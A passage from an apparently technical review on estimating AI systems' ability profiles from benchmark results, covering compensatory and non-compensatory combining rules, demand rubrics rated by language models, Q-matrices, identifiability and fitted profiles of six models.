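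The subtasks serve the same purpose as the control task with the reward in plain view. They also make it possible to test the theory of stages. Embretson and Yang use the combined results to estimate the chance that a person solves the whole item after passing both subtasks, and the chance after failing at least one. These correspond to the 0.9 and 0.1 in the hidden-reward example. If the second chance were as high as the first, the subtasks would have little to do with how people solve the items.

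To measure how much subtasks help, Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people with two unrelated abilities answering 15 items. Ability estimates from the subtask results alone correlated with the true abilities at 0.91. Adding the results on whole items raised this to 0.93. With whole items alone, the correlation was about 0.82, and the estimate of the first ability also correlated slightly with the second ability, at 0.19. Subtasks help partly because they supply more answers per person.

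Evaluators can sometimes manage without subtasks if they know why items are hard. In a test of abstract reasoning, for example, Embretson separated working memory from general control processes. Earlier studies had shown that the number and level of the rules in a puzzle predicted its difficulty. A measurement layout uses stated demands in a similar way. The original multicomponent model assumed that every item had the same stages, which is unrealistic for a broad test. In *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, Embretson and Yang later extended it to tests whose items need different components.

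### When the wrong rule matters

For many human tests, the choice of rule makes little difference. Spray and colleagues simulated a 20-item test under a weighted sum and under a product, matching the items so that the same share of people passed each one under both rules. To tell the two versions apart reliably, a researcher would need 1,678 total scores from each if the two abilities were unrelated, and 15,311 if they had a correlation of 0.75. Even an ideal observer who knew everything relevant about the two models would guess the right rule from a single answer at most 60% of the time.

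The rules often agree because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the other, and all the rules give similar predictions for people whose two abilities are about equal. The largest differences in Spray and colleagues' simulation were for people with at least one low ability.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) examines how fitting the wrong rule affects ability estimates for people with uneven profiles. Its example is the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which requires both fractions and algebra. Suppose results follow the product rule but a researcher fits a weighted sum. The weighted sum predicts that a student who is excellent at algebra and poor at fractions will often solve such problems. Because the student keeps failing them, the fitted ability estimates are too low, mainly the one for algebra. Students near the average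 on both abilities get estimates that are slightly too high. Earlier studies that averaged the errors over all students had found almost no difference between the two rules.

Assuming the wrong rule can cause a large error in the estimated abilities. If the agent with margins of +2 and −2 follows the product rule, it passes about 10% of the time. An evaluator who assumes the mean rule needs an average margin of −2.14 to explain that pass rate. If control tasks have fixed the weaker margin at −2, the evaluator will estimate the stronger one at about −2.3 instead of +2. If the battery includes tasks that need only the stronger ability, they would pull the estimate back up.

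AI systems often have very uneven abilities, so findings that compensatory and non-compensatory rules are interchangeable for people give little reason to think they are interchangeable for AI. However, the parameters of non-compensatory models are harder to estimate accurately (*Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, 2026).

### Choosing a rule by simulation

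Prunty and colleagues used the soft minimum to profile language models on eight abilities, and chose the temperature by simulation. They created 20 synthetic agents with known abilities and simulated their results on 19,535 benchmark questions. They estimated the abilities from those results and checked how well the estimates correlated with the true values across the 20 agents. They did this at five temperatures, adjusting the intercept each time so that the agents passed 60% of the questions on average.

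| Correlation with true ability | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight abilities | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Worst of the eight | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Information integration and control | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

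The mean rule (t = 0) did worst on the abilities that almost every question needs, such as language and information integration. This is because the mean rule uses only the total of two abilities when every question needs both, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. If two abilities are uncorrelated and vary equally across agents, their total alone has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The 0.61 and 0.67 in the table therefore don't show that the results separated the two abilities.

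Under the soft minimum, the ability with the smallest margin has the most influence. With margins of +2 and −2 and t = 1, a small change in the weaker ability affects z about 55 times as much as the same change in the stronger one. Since demands vary between questions, different abilities are the bottleneck on different questions, which helps to separate them. But an ability that is seldom the bottleneck has little effect on the results. That may be why the estimates of instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how objects, actions and events can bring about an outcome) got worse as t rose.

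Prunty and colleagues chose t = 1 because the worst correlation was highest there. The evidence for 1 over 2 is weak, since the two correlations differ by only 0.04 and, with 20 agents, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.90. In their other two checks, the results narrowed the priors most at t = 1, but the average error of the estimates was smallest at t = 2. The evidence against the mean rule (t = 0) is much stronger, since t = 1 did better on all three checks.

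But this argument is about which rule is easiest to work with. At each temperature, the simulation used the same rule to generate the results and to estimate abilities from them, so it shows how well an evaluator could recover the abilities of agents that follow that rule. It provides no evidence about which rule real agents follow, a question Prunty and colleagues leave to future work. If real agents compensate more than the soft minimum allows, their profiles will understate their weaknesses. For example, an agent that follows the mean rule passes half the tasks on which its margins are +2 and −2. With the stronger margin fixed at +2, an evaluator using the soft minimum at t = 1 would estimate the weaker one at −0.6 instead of −2.

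### Evidence from real models

Researchers can test which rule real agents follow by fitting several rules to the same results and comparing their predictions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using results from 11 language models on 1,040 planning questions. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files. A fitted model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly using the product rule, compared with 84.7% using a sum. The typical probability it gave to the actual result was 0.72 with the product rule and 0.70 with the sum. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one planning ability can't fully offset weakness in the other.

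The gain is modest, and the sum was a weak baseline. It gave both abilities a weight of 1 on every question, so only their total affected the predictions. That effectively made it a one-ability model, and it predicted the same share of answers correctly as the explicit one-ability model did. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that these questions involve more than one ability, but much weaker evidence about whether the abilities compensate for each other. A fairer test would include a weighted sum whose weights differ between questions, but Huang and colleagues did not include such a model.

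## How is it decided what each task demands?

All the combining rules work on margins, so an error in a task's demand rating makes the margin wrong too. If an evaluator rates every task one level too hard, the model will estimate every ability one level too high. The ratings also affect which ability a failure is attributed to. An evaluator can separate logical reasoning from knowledge of chemistry only if some questions need a lot of one and little of the other, and the ratings correctly identify those questions.

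Evaluators rate a task's demands using its physical features, written scales with several levels, or yes-or-no lists of the skills it needs.

### Physical features

The designer of an arena task decides where to put the reward and how big to make it, so nobody has to estimate its distance or size. The designer can also change one feature without changing the others. Researchers still have to judge which ability a feature tests. For example, Burden and colleagues treated a reward behind the agent as a demand on navigation, although an agent also uses its vision when it turns round to look for something.

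Text questions rarely have features like these. A designer could write logic puzzles that take two, three or four steps, but Zhou and colleagues chose not to build their scales this way. Steps in different kinds of puzzle are not comparable with each other or with units of medical knowledge.

### Graded rubrics

Zhou and colleagues instead wrote 18 rubrics. Each describes how much of one thing a question demands, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (very high or beyond), with three example questions for every level. Eleven of the rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. A question about a story in which a character is wrong about where her marble is might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

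The other two rubrics deal with confounds. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Ten easy additions that all have to be right are harder than one, but they don't need more arithmetical ability. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

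To make the levels comparable across rubrics, Zhou and colleagues tied them to the share of people who could answer a question at each level. About one person in 10 should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. This is a rule of thumb based on education statistics, not on people's answers to these questions.

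OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions. It received one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Zhou and colleagues used this method on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They call the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Their human raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so rating every question on every rubric by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

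To check GPT-4o's ratings, five members of the team rated 50 questions on each rubric, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are as spread out as random choices. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before the discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings. GPT-4o's lowest agreement with those ratings was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

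These numbers are less impressive than they look. On a scale with six levels, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score 0.83 by the usual formula. An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with a typical disagreement of almost a whole level. The human raters also belonged to the team behind the rubrics, and outsiders might agree with GPT-4o less. (One passage of the paper describes the same figures as rank correlations, which would be stronger evidence, but the table and the methods section give them as r_WG.)

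The ratings also help show what existing benchmarks measure. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but according to the ratings it also demands a good deal of most other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of demands that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

### Reading an ability off a curve

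Zhou and colleagues estimate one ability at a time. For each level of an ability's rubric, they keep only the questions on which no other demand exceeds that level. For example, one medical question demands level 2 in identifying relevant information but level 5 in applied science. They leave this question out when they estimate the ability to identify relevant information, because a model that fails it probably lacks the medical knowledge.

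They then calculate the share of the remaining questions that the model passes at each level of demand, and fit a logistic curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%. In practice they use the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number for any model that almost always passes the easiest questions.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on its answers to 3,785 questions, of which it passed 62%. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its pass rate at level 5 and its estimated ability would stay the same.

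The ability estimates are less reliable for strong models. The collection has few questions at level 5, and OpenAI's o1 passed 84% of all the questions, so the data contain little information about where it starts to fail. To make the fitted curve fall, Zhou and colleagues assume that success is zero at a hypothetical level 20 and give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

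Their profiles of 15 language models look plausible. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

### How well the selection works

Choosing questions this way only partly excludes other demands, because it allows ties between demands. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in natural science but only 3 in logic. Some questions need level 4 of both, and the model will often fail them because of the logic. These failures also count against its science ability.

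The selection also gets weaker as the level rises. At level 1, it removes every question with any other demand above 1, but at level 5 it removes nothing, because no demand can be higher than 5. The estimates for strong models depend most on the hardest questions, which the selection filters least.

A stricter rule would leave too little data. Questions that need only one ability are rare, and a collection with one question for every combination of levels would need 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion.

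A joint model handles ties better in principle. Prunty and colleagues rated their own set of benchmark questions with similar rubrics, and put all the ratings into a measurement layout that estimates every ability at once. In the example above, the tested model would pass questions that need level 4 of science and level 1 of logic. Those passes would be evidence that it knows the science, so the joint model would attribute its failures on the tied questions mainly to logic. The joint model can also use the questions that Zhou and colleagues' method discards, which for Llama's natural science curve are more than three quarters of the total.

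A joint model needs a combining rule, and the wrong rule biases the estimates. Zhou and colleagues' curves don't need one. Neither method can separate two abilities that nearly always have the same ratings, so Prunty and colleagues merged overlapping demands.

### Do the ratings predict results?

If the ratings capture real properties of the questions, they should help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's results from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared it with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a second random forest that used an average of numerical representations of the question's words.

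The table shows the chance that each method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
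| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model at telling passes from failures, although training took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings did better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. But the predictions got noticeably worse for reasoning models. The score for predicting o1's results fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

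This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about difficulty that carries over to new questions. It is much weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the random forest never uses them and instead learns directly from the ratings how each model's success varies. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted results about as well as all 18, so the prediction test does little to show that 18 separate scales are needed.

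### Lists of skills

Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, use a simpler kind of rating. Each ability is a narrow skill that a test-taker has either mastered or not. A table called a Q-matrix has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 if the item needs the skill and a 0 if it doesn't. The cooperation tags in the Melting Pot contest, where AI agents play games in groups, form the same kind of table.

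A common model of this type is called DINA. It has two numbers for each item:

P(success) = c if the test-taker has mastered every skill the item needs, and g otherwise

The chance of a slip is 1 − c, and the chance of passing by a guess is g. The earlier hidden-reward example was a DINA model with two skills, where c = 0.9 and g = 0.1. In its Q-matrix, the row for the hidden-reward task has a 1 for both object permanence and navigation, and the row for the control task has a 1 only for navigation.

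In that example the chances were given, but in practice the model estimates c and g for each item from the results of many test-takers, while also estimating which skills each of them has mastered. The estimates therefore depend on which test-takers were included, unlike those of a measurement layout. A yes-or-no list also leaves out how much of a skill an item needs. An item that needs a little algebra and one that needs a lot both get a 1, and only the items' own parameters can reflect the difference.

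Experts usually fill in the Q-matrix by hand, but this is impractical for thousands of questions. Two studies from 2026 automated it.

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini listed an average of 2.9 skills per question. Many of its 13,276 different labels meant nearly the same thing, so Arda and colleagues grouped them by meaning into 100 skills, leaving an average of 1.5 per question. They then fitted a neural version of a cognitive diagnosis model to the results of 3,811 language models. In this version, mastery is a number between 0 and 1, and a neural network combines the skills, constrained so that more mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

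Three engineers checked 780 of the links between questions and skills, and a majority accepted 84% of them. One skill, judging the truth of nested statements, covers 1,880 questions, while more than a third of the skills cover fewer than ten. Some links look wrong. For example, the "quadratic formula" skill includes a question about the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges, which doesn't need the formula.

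The named skills made the profiles much more stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained their model from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. A rival model with hundreds of unnamed dimensions had a correlation of about zero, and at most 0.43 after they rotated its dimensions to match. But every run used the same Q-matrix, so this test doesn't measure instability in the labels. When GPT-4o-mini labelled a subset of the questions twice, the words in the two sets of labels overlapped by 73%. The labels it gave when it also saw the solutions overlapped by only 37% with those it gave from the questions alone.

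The profiles were less useful for prediction. On new questions from the same benchmarks, the rival model distinguished passes from failures slightly better, scoring 0.75 against 0.72. When Arda and colleagues left two whole benchmarks out of the training data, their model scored 0.47 on them, slightly worse than guessing. After they accounted for each AI model's accuracy on 38 subtasks, the correlation between estimated mastery and accuracy on new questions dropped to 0.02, so a table of subtask scores would have been about as informative as the profiles.

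Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, treated the automatic Q-matrix as a first guess. They turned the text of each question and its solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar questions together. For 903 hard mathematics problems, this produced 28 groups, and they treated each group as one skill. They then revised the matrix using the results of 2,765 language models. If a 1 for an entry explains the passes and failures much better than a 0, the entry is set to 1, even if the first guess was 0.

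With 28 skills there are 2^28 (about 268 million) possible profiles, so checking every profile for every model would be very slow. The algorithm instead updates one skill of one model, or one entry of the matrix, at a time. The original groups are mostly intact in the final matrix, but some problems have added skills and others have moved to a different skill. Revising the matrix this way can correct mistakes in the text-based guess, but it also makes the ratings depend on which models were in the data. Stated demands were supposed to avoid that dependence.

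### When two language models rate the same questions

Prunty and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rate 19,576 questions on 18 abilities. Their list differs from Zhou and colleagues' and includes several kinds of memory. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities on which the two models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.09 or less: attention and inhibitory control (staying focused on the task), and prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned).

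The other 16 had rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.81. The lowest of these indicate weak agreement about which questions need more of an ability. Prunty and colleagues report that the two raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for every ability they kept. But most of the demands in their set are low. In the final ratings, for example, 97% of questions have a language demand of 1 or 2, and two raters who chose between those levels at random would always be within one level of each other.

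Some of the disagreement was systematic, with GPT-4o giving higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini for memory of facts. Prunty and colleagues averaged the two ratings, which reduces the influence of either model's bias but can't remove a mistake that both models make.

### Is it circular to use language models as raters?

Prunty and colleagues raise the objection that language models are rating the questions used to test language models. They reply that the two roles are separate, because the rater only applies a rubric that contains the judgement of human experts. They add that other research has established that language models agree well with human experts on this kind of task.

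The reply is right that the method isn't strictly circular, since the rater does not see which questions the tested models pass. But some of the support for the reply is weak. The two studies that Prunty and colleagues cite on agreement with experts are about judging chatbots' answers and conversations, not rating task demands. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human raters is more relevant. Also, although the roles of rater and tested model are separate, the same model can fill both. Gemini 3 Flash was a rater and one of the six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled, and GPT-4o was the rater and one of the 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study.

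There is no clear sign that using GPT-4o's ratings favoured GPT-4o. Its results were the easiest to predict from those ratings, but they were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that didn't use them.

A more serious worry is that the rater and the tested models may share blind spots. If a question contains a trap that language models tend not to notice, the rater will rate its demand too low and the tested models will fail it. They will then appear to have failed an easy question, and their estimated abilities will be too low. Using raters from two companies helps only if their blind spots differ. Testing predictions on new benchmarks provides a partial check, because ratings that missed most of what makes questions hard would predict poorly.

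Even if human raters were perfect, the rubrics would still describe what a question demands of a person, and an AI system may reach the answer in a different way. In programming, for example, Prunty and colleagues note that people rely on planning and practised skills, while AI systems may often succeed by matching statistical patterns. They conclude that the ratings need to be tested against how systems perform in actual use.

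### What wrong ratings do to the estimates

The damage from misrating questions depends on the kind of mistake, and random mistakes in both directions mostly blur the estimates. Suppose an agent passes everything up to level 3 and fails everything above it. If a fifth of the questions rated 3 belong at level 4, and a fifth of those rated 4 belong at level 3, the agent will pass 80% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. Its decline looks more gradual than it is, but the 50% point stays halfway between the two levels.

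If all the ratings on one scale are a level too high, every agent's ability on that scale comes out a level too high. This doesn't change how the agents rank on that ability, but it does change how the ability compares with others. Prunty and colleagues found that language models are strongest at remembering facts and weakest at object permanence. Because they don't assume that a given level means the same difficulty on different scales, part of this contrast may come from differences between the scales.

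A missing demand can do much more harm. Suppose the earlier agent, under the product rule, has a margin of +2 in science and −2 in logic. If the ratings leave out logic, the model can fit the low pass rate only by lowering its estimate of the agent's science ability, which comes out about four levels too low.

Listing a skill that a task doesn't need has the opposite effect, because an agent that passes gets credit for an ability it didn't use. This may have happened with one of Arda and colleagues' questions, which lists keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue in Urdu as its two skills. Models that had mastered only the word-count skill passed 97% of the time, while models that had mastered both passed 93% of the time. Arda and colleagues conclude that either skill is enough, but the question may also barely need the Urdu skill.

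Liu and colleagues tested how well their algorithm could use test results to correct a faulty Q-matrix. They simulated test-takers with known skills, replaced 10% of the entries in the correct matrix with random 0s and 1s, and gave the algorithm the faulty version as its starting point. With 30 skills, this adds about 1.4 unneeded skills to the average item but removes only one in twenty of the needed ones. In the hardest condition, with 500 test-takers and 1,000 items, the algorithm recovered the exact list of skills for 86% of items and the exact skill profile for 51% of test-takers. With 3,000 test-takers, it recovered the list for essentially every item but still only 61% of the profiles. Doubling the number of items helped much more, raising the share of profiles recovered to 94%.

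These mistakes were random, and most of them were additions. A language model that rates real questions is more likely to repeat the same mistake, such as overlooking a skill that the text never mentions. The human check of Arda and colleagues' matrix would not have caught such an omission either, because the engineers judged only whether each listed skill was needed, not whether the list was complete.

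## When can the results tell two abilities apart?

Several ability profiles may fit the results equally well, even if every demand rating is correct. An ability is identifiable if profiles that differ in it always lead to different predictions, so that enough data of the same kind would narrow it to one value. Identifiability depends on the model and the mix of tasks, so testing an agent on more tasks of the same mix doesn't change it.

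### Demands that rise together

In the self-driving car example, suppose the bendier roads are also the foggier ones, so that each drive has the same demand level for bends as for fog. Under the mean rule, the car's chance of success then depends only on the sum of its two abilities. A car with an ability of 4 for fog and 2 for bends would have the same chance of success on every drive as a car with 2 and 4, or with 3 and 3. Even a million more drives like these would only show that the two abilities add up to 6, not how large each one is.

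The other combining rules do little to help tell the two abilities apart. Under the soft minimum with t = 1, abilities of 4 and 2 give the same predictions as 2 and 4, or as 2.57 for both. Under the product rule, how success declines on harder drives would show that one ability is 4 and the other is 2, but not which is which.

A Bayesian model returns an estimate for each ability even when the results can't tell the two apart. If both have the same normal prior, the mean rule puts both estimates at about 3, whatever the true abilities are. The warning signs are that both abilities have wide posterior distributions and that the sampled profiles with a high ability for fog have a low ability for bends.

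A partial overlap can also make a model's estimates wrong. Burden and colleagues tested their object permanence layout on simulated agents. One agent had object permanence only in tasks where a reward drops behind one of several screens, and it passed just 10% of the other kinds of task. The layout had no variable for the kind of task, and all the other hidden-reward tasks contained platforms. The agent's failures therefore showed up in the estimates as a lack of object permanence combined with trouble on platforms.

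### Control tasks and crossed designs

A control task can separate two abilities by requiring only one of them. If the car also drives bendy roads in clear weather, those drives show that its ability for bends is 2, and the foggy drives then imply that its ability for fog is 4. For the tasks with the screens, Burden and colleagues used 359 versions that require object permanence and 239 controls in which the reward stays visible.

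This subtraction works because the evaluator has fixed how much each ability counts. Many latent-variable models estimate those weights from the results, and then one kind of control task is not enough. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, consider a test in which half the items need only ability 1 and half need both abilities. They prove that ability 2 is not identifiable, even with infinitely many items and test-takers. Results on the items that need both depend on this sum:

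weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂

If we replace ability₂ with ability₁ + ability₂ for every test-taker, and reduce weight₁ by weight₂, the sum stays the same. We therefore cannot use the model to tell a pure second ability from a blend of the two.

Chen and colleagues show that, in models of this type, an ability is identifiable exactly when no other ability is needed by every kind of item that needs it. No item has to test one ability alone. In a crossed design with three abilities, for example, some items need abilities 1 and 2, some need 1 and 3, and some need 2 and 3. If the weights are equal and the results fix the sums of these pairs at 5, 6 and 7, then ability 1 is (5 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 2, ability 2 is 3 and ability 3 is 4. Such designs are useful for abilities like object permanence, which is hard to test without also requiring some movement or language.

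Crossed pairs fail, however, when a task needs every one of its skills and skills are either present or absent, as in the DINA model. An agent with exactly one of the three skills would lack something on every item, so its results would look the same as those of an agent with none. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, work out what a DINA test needs if the evaluator also has to estimate the chances of slips and guesses:

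- For each skill, at least one item requires that skill alone.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item per skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

One simulation used a ten-item test that broke only the last condition, with one item for each of two skills and eight that needed both. Even with 100,000 test-takers, two sets of estimates fitted the results equally well. One set correctly put the chance of guessing at 0.20 for both single-skill items, while the other put it at 0.32 and 0.05.

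### Merging overlapping demands

Existing benchmarks rarely have a crossed design, because hard questions tend to be demanding in many ways at once. To deal with this in their August 2026 study of language models, Prunty and colleagues selected questions from 22 benchmarks so that rare, high demands were somewhat more common than usual. The benchmarks covered subjects such as medicine, social norms, stories and planning. After the researchers removed questions with invalid ratings, 19,535 remained, each with ratings from 0 to 5 on the 16 abilities for which the two raters agreed well enough.

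Many of these ratings rose and fell together across questions. Prunty and colleagues therefore grouped the abilities by the correlations between their ratings, and stopped merging once the correlation between groups fell to about 0.5. Language, object permanence, episodic memory (remembering events) and semantic memory (remembering facts) stayed separate. The other 12 abilities became four composites:

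- **Social cognition** combines reasoning about other minds with perceiving emotions.
- **Instrumental reasoning** combines causal reasoning with recognising what things can be used for.
- **Information integration and control** combines working memory, cognitive flexibility, pattern recognition and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).
- **Action planning and simulation** combines planning, memory for procedures, imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning.

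Merging abilities avoids reporting distinctions that the questions can't support. It doesn't show that the abilities are the same, and a different set of questions might separate them. Merging also hides some of the most useful questions. The demand for a composite is the average of its parts, so a question rated 4 for planning and 0 for the other three parts gets only a 1 for the composite "action planning and simulation". The question would be good evidence about planning in particular, but a system that fails it because of the planning will appear to have failed an easy question.

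### The shape and height of a profile

The model for these eight abilities uses the soft minimum with t = 1:

z = a − log(mean of exp(−margin))

If we add k to all eight of an agent's abilities and subtract k from the intercept a, z stays the same on every question. Every margin rises by k, so every exponential shrinks by a factor of exp(k), and so does their mean. The logarithm of the mean falls by k, which raises z by k, and the lower intercept cancels that rise. For example, an agent with abilities of 5, 4 and 1 and an intercept of −1 has the same predicted results as one with abilities of 4, 3 and 0 and an intercept of 0.

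An agent's results can therefore determine the differences between its abilities, but not their average. The arena layout avoided this problem because it had no intercept. A similar problem arises when the wording of a question can change the result. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model's abilities are unidentifiable unless the evaluator makes some assumption about the effects of wording, such as that they average to zero over natural wordings.

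Prunty and colleagues also used 20 synthetic agents to measure how much the intercept matters. They estimated each agent's abilities in three ways: with a separate intercept for each agent, with one shared intercept, and with the true intercept supplied.

| | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept | True intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with true height | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
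| Effective number of separate abilities (at most 8) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy in picking the more suitable of two agents for a type of work | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The effective number of abilities is calculated from the correlations between the eight abilities in the posterior. It would be 8 if the uncertainty about each ability were unrelated to the uncertainty about the others, and 1 if all eight always rose or fell together. With separate intercepts, an agent's abilities largely rise or fall together. This hardly affects finding an agent's weakest ability, but it makes comparisons between agents unreliable. Picking the more suitable of two agents was then barely more accurate than chance.

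Sharing an intercept fixes each agent's level relative to the others, but not the level of the whole group. Adding k to every ability of every agent and subtracting k from the shared intercept leaves the predictions unchanged, so the group's level has to come from the prior. Each ability has a normal prior with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The synthetic agents were drawn from that same distribution, so the prior was correct for them. For six real systems, the 48 estimated abilities average 3.01, almost exactly the prior mean, so the absolute level of these profiles reflects what the prior assumed.

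The shared intercept has two other drawbacks. Adding or removing a system can move the common reference point, so Prunty and colleagues warn against comparing heights between separate analyses. Stated demands here make only the shape of an agent's estimates independent of the other agents. The model also treats any difference between systems as a difference in the eight abilities, so a system that often gave its answers in the wrong format, for example, would appear less able. The simulation could not reveal this problem because all the synthetic agents had the same intercept.

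### Slopes and weights

Ability can also trade off against how much each demand level matters. A more general model would replace each margin with this:

weight × (ability − slope × demand)

Suppose an agent's result on a question depends on weight × (ability − slope × demand), where the weight is how strongly the ability affects the result and the slope is how much harder each extra level of demand makes the question. A weight of 2, an ability of 3 and a slope of 1 give 6 − 2 × demand. A weight of 1, an ability of 6 and a slope of 2 give the same expression. One agent's results therefore fit both versions equally well, although the ability is twice as high in the second.

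Prunty and colleagues therefore set every weight and every slope to 1, because they argue that a single agent's results cannot separate the slope from the ability even when the weight is fixed. This is strictly true only if every question has the same demand. If demands vary, the evaluator can observe both where success starts to fall and how quickly it falls. But the argument is nearly right for an ability like language, where almost all the demands are at level 1 or 2.

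Fixing the slopes can distort the ability estimates. Suppose a system's success falls only half as fast with each level of demand as the model assumes. To match the results at an average demand of 2, the model has to set the ability one level too high. If the demand rating has almost no effect on success, the model can fit the results only by setting the ability so high that it is rarely the bottleneck.

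### Six real systems

Prunty and colleagues fitted the model to six systems from Google and OpenAI. They estimated each system's abilities from its own passes and failures on all 19,535 questions, and the six systems share one intercept. The table gives the posterior means, which have standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.52.

| Ability | Questions that need it | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
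|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 99% | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 100% | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
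| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |

Semantic memory is the highest ability for five of the six systems, and object permanence is the lowest for four. Prunty and colleagues conclude that current systems are strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions.

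The raw results give some support to the claim that the systems are weak at object permanence. On average, they passed 46% of the questions that need it, which implies that they passed about 66% of the others. But the questions that need object permanence may also be harder in ways that the ratings miss. Since most of the benchmarks are text-based, the result mainly reflects how well the systems keep track of things in a description, which is different from finding a reward behind a wall.

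The evidence on semantic memory is less direct. Nearly every question requires some factual knowledge, so the estimate depends on how success changes with the amount required. With a fixed slope, a very high estimate could arise either because the systems know so much that they rarely fail for lack of facts, or because the ratings are a poor guide to which facts language models find hard.

The questions are too easy to settle this. No question reaches level 5 on any of the eight abilities, and only 7% of those that need semantic memory are at level 4. Four of the systems have estimates above 6, which is possible because the overall height of the estimates is arbitrary. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's semantic memory is 6.0 levels above its object permanence, and the questions that need either ability only run from level 1 to level 4, so at least one of the two estimates will be outside the tested range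 however far we shift the whole profile. Outside that range, the results can show that an ability is high or low, but they provide little evidence of how high or low.

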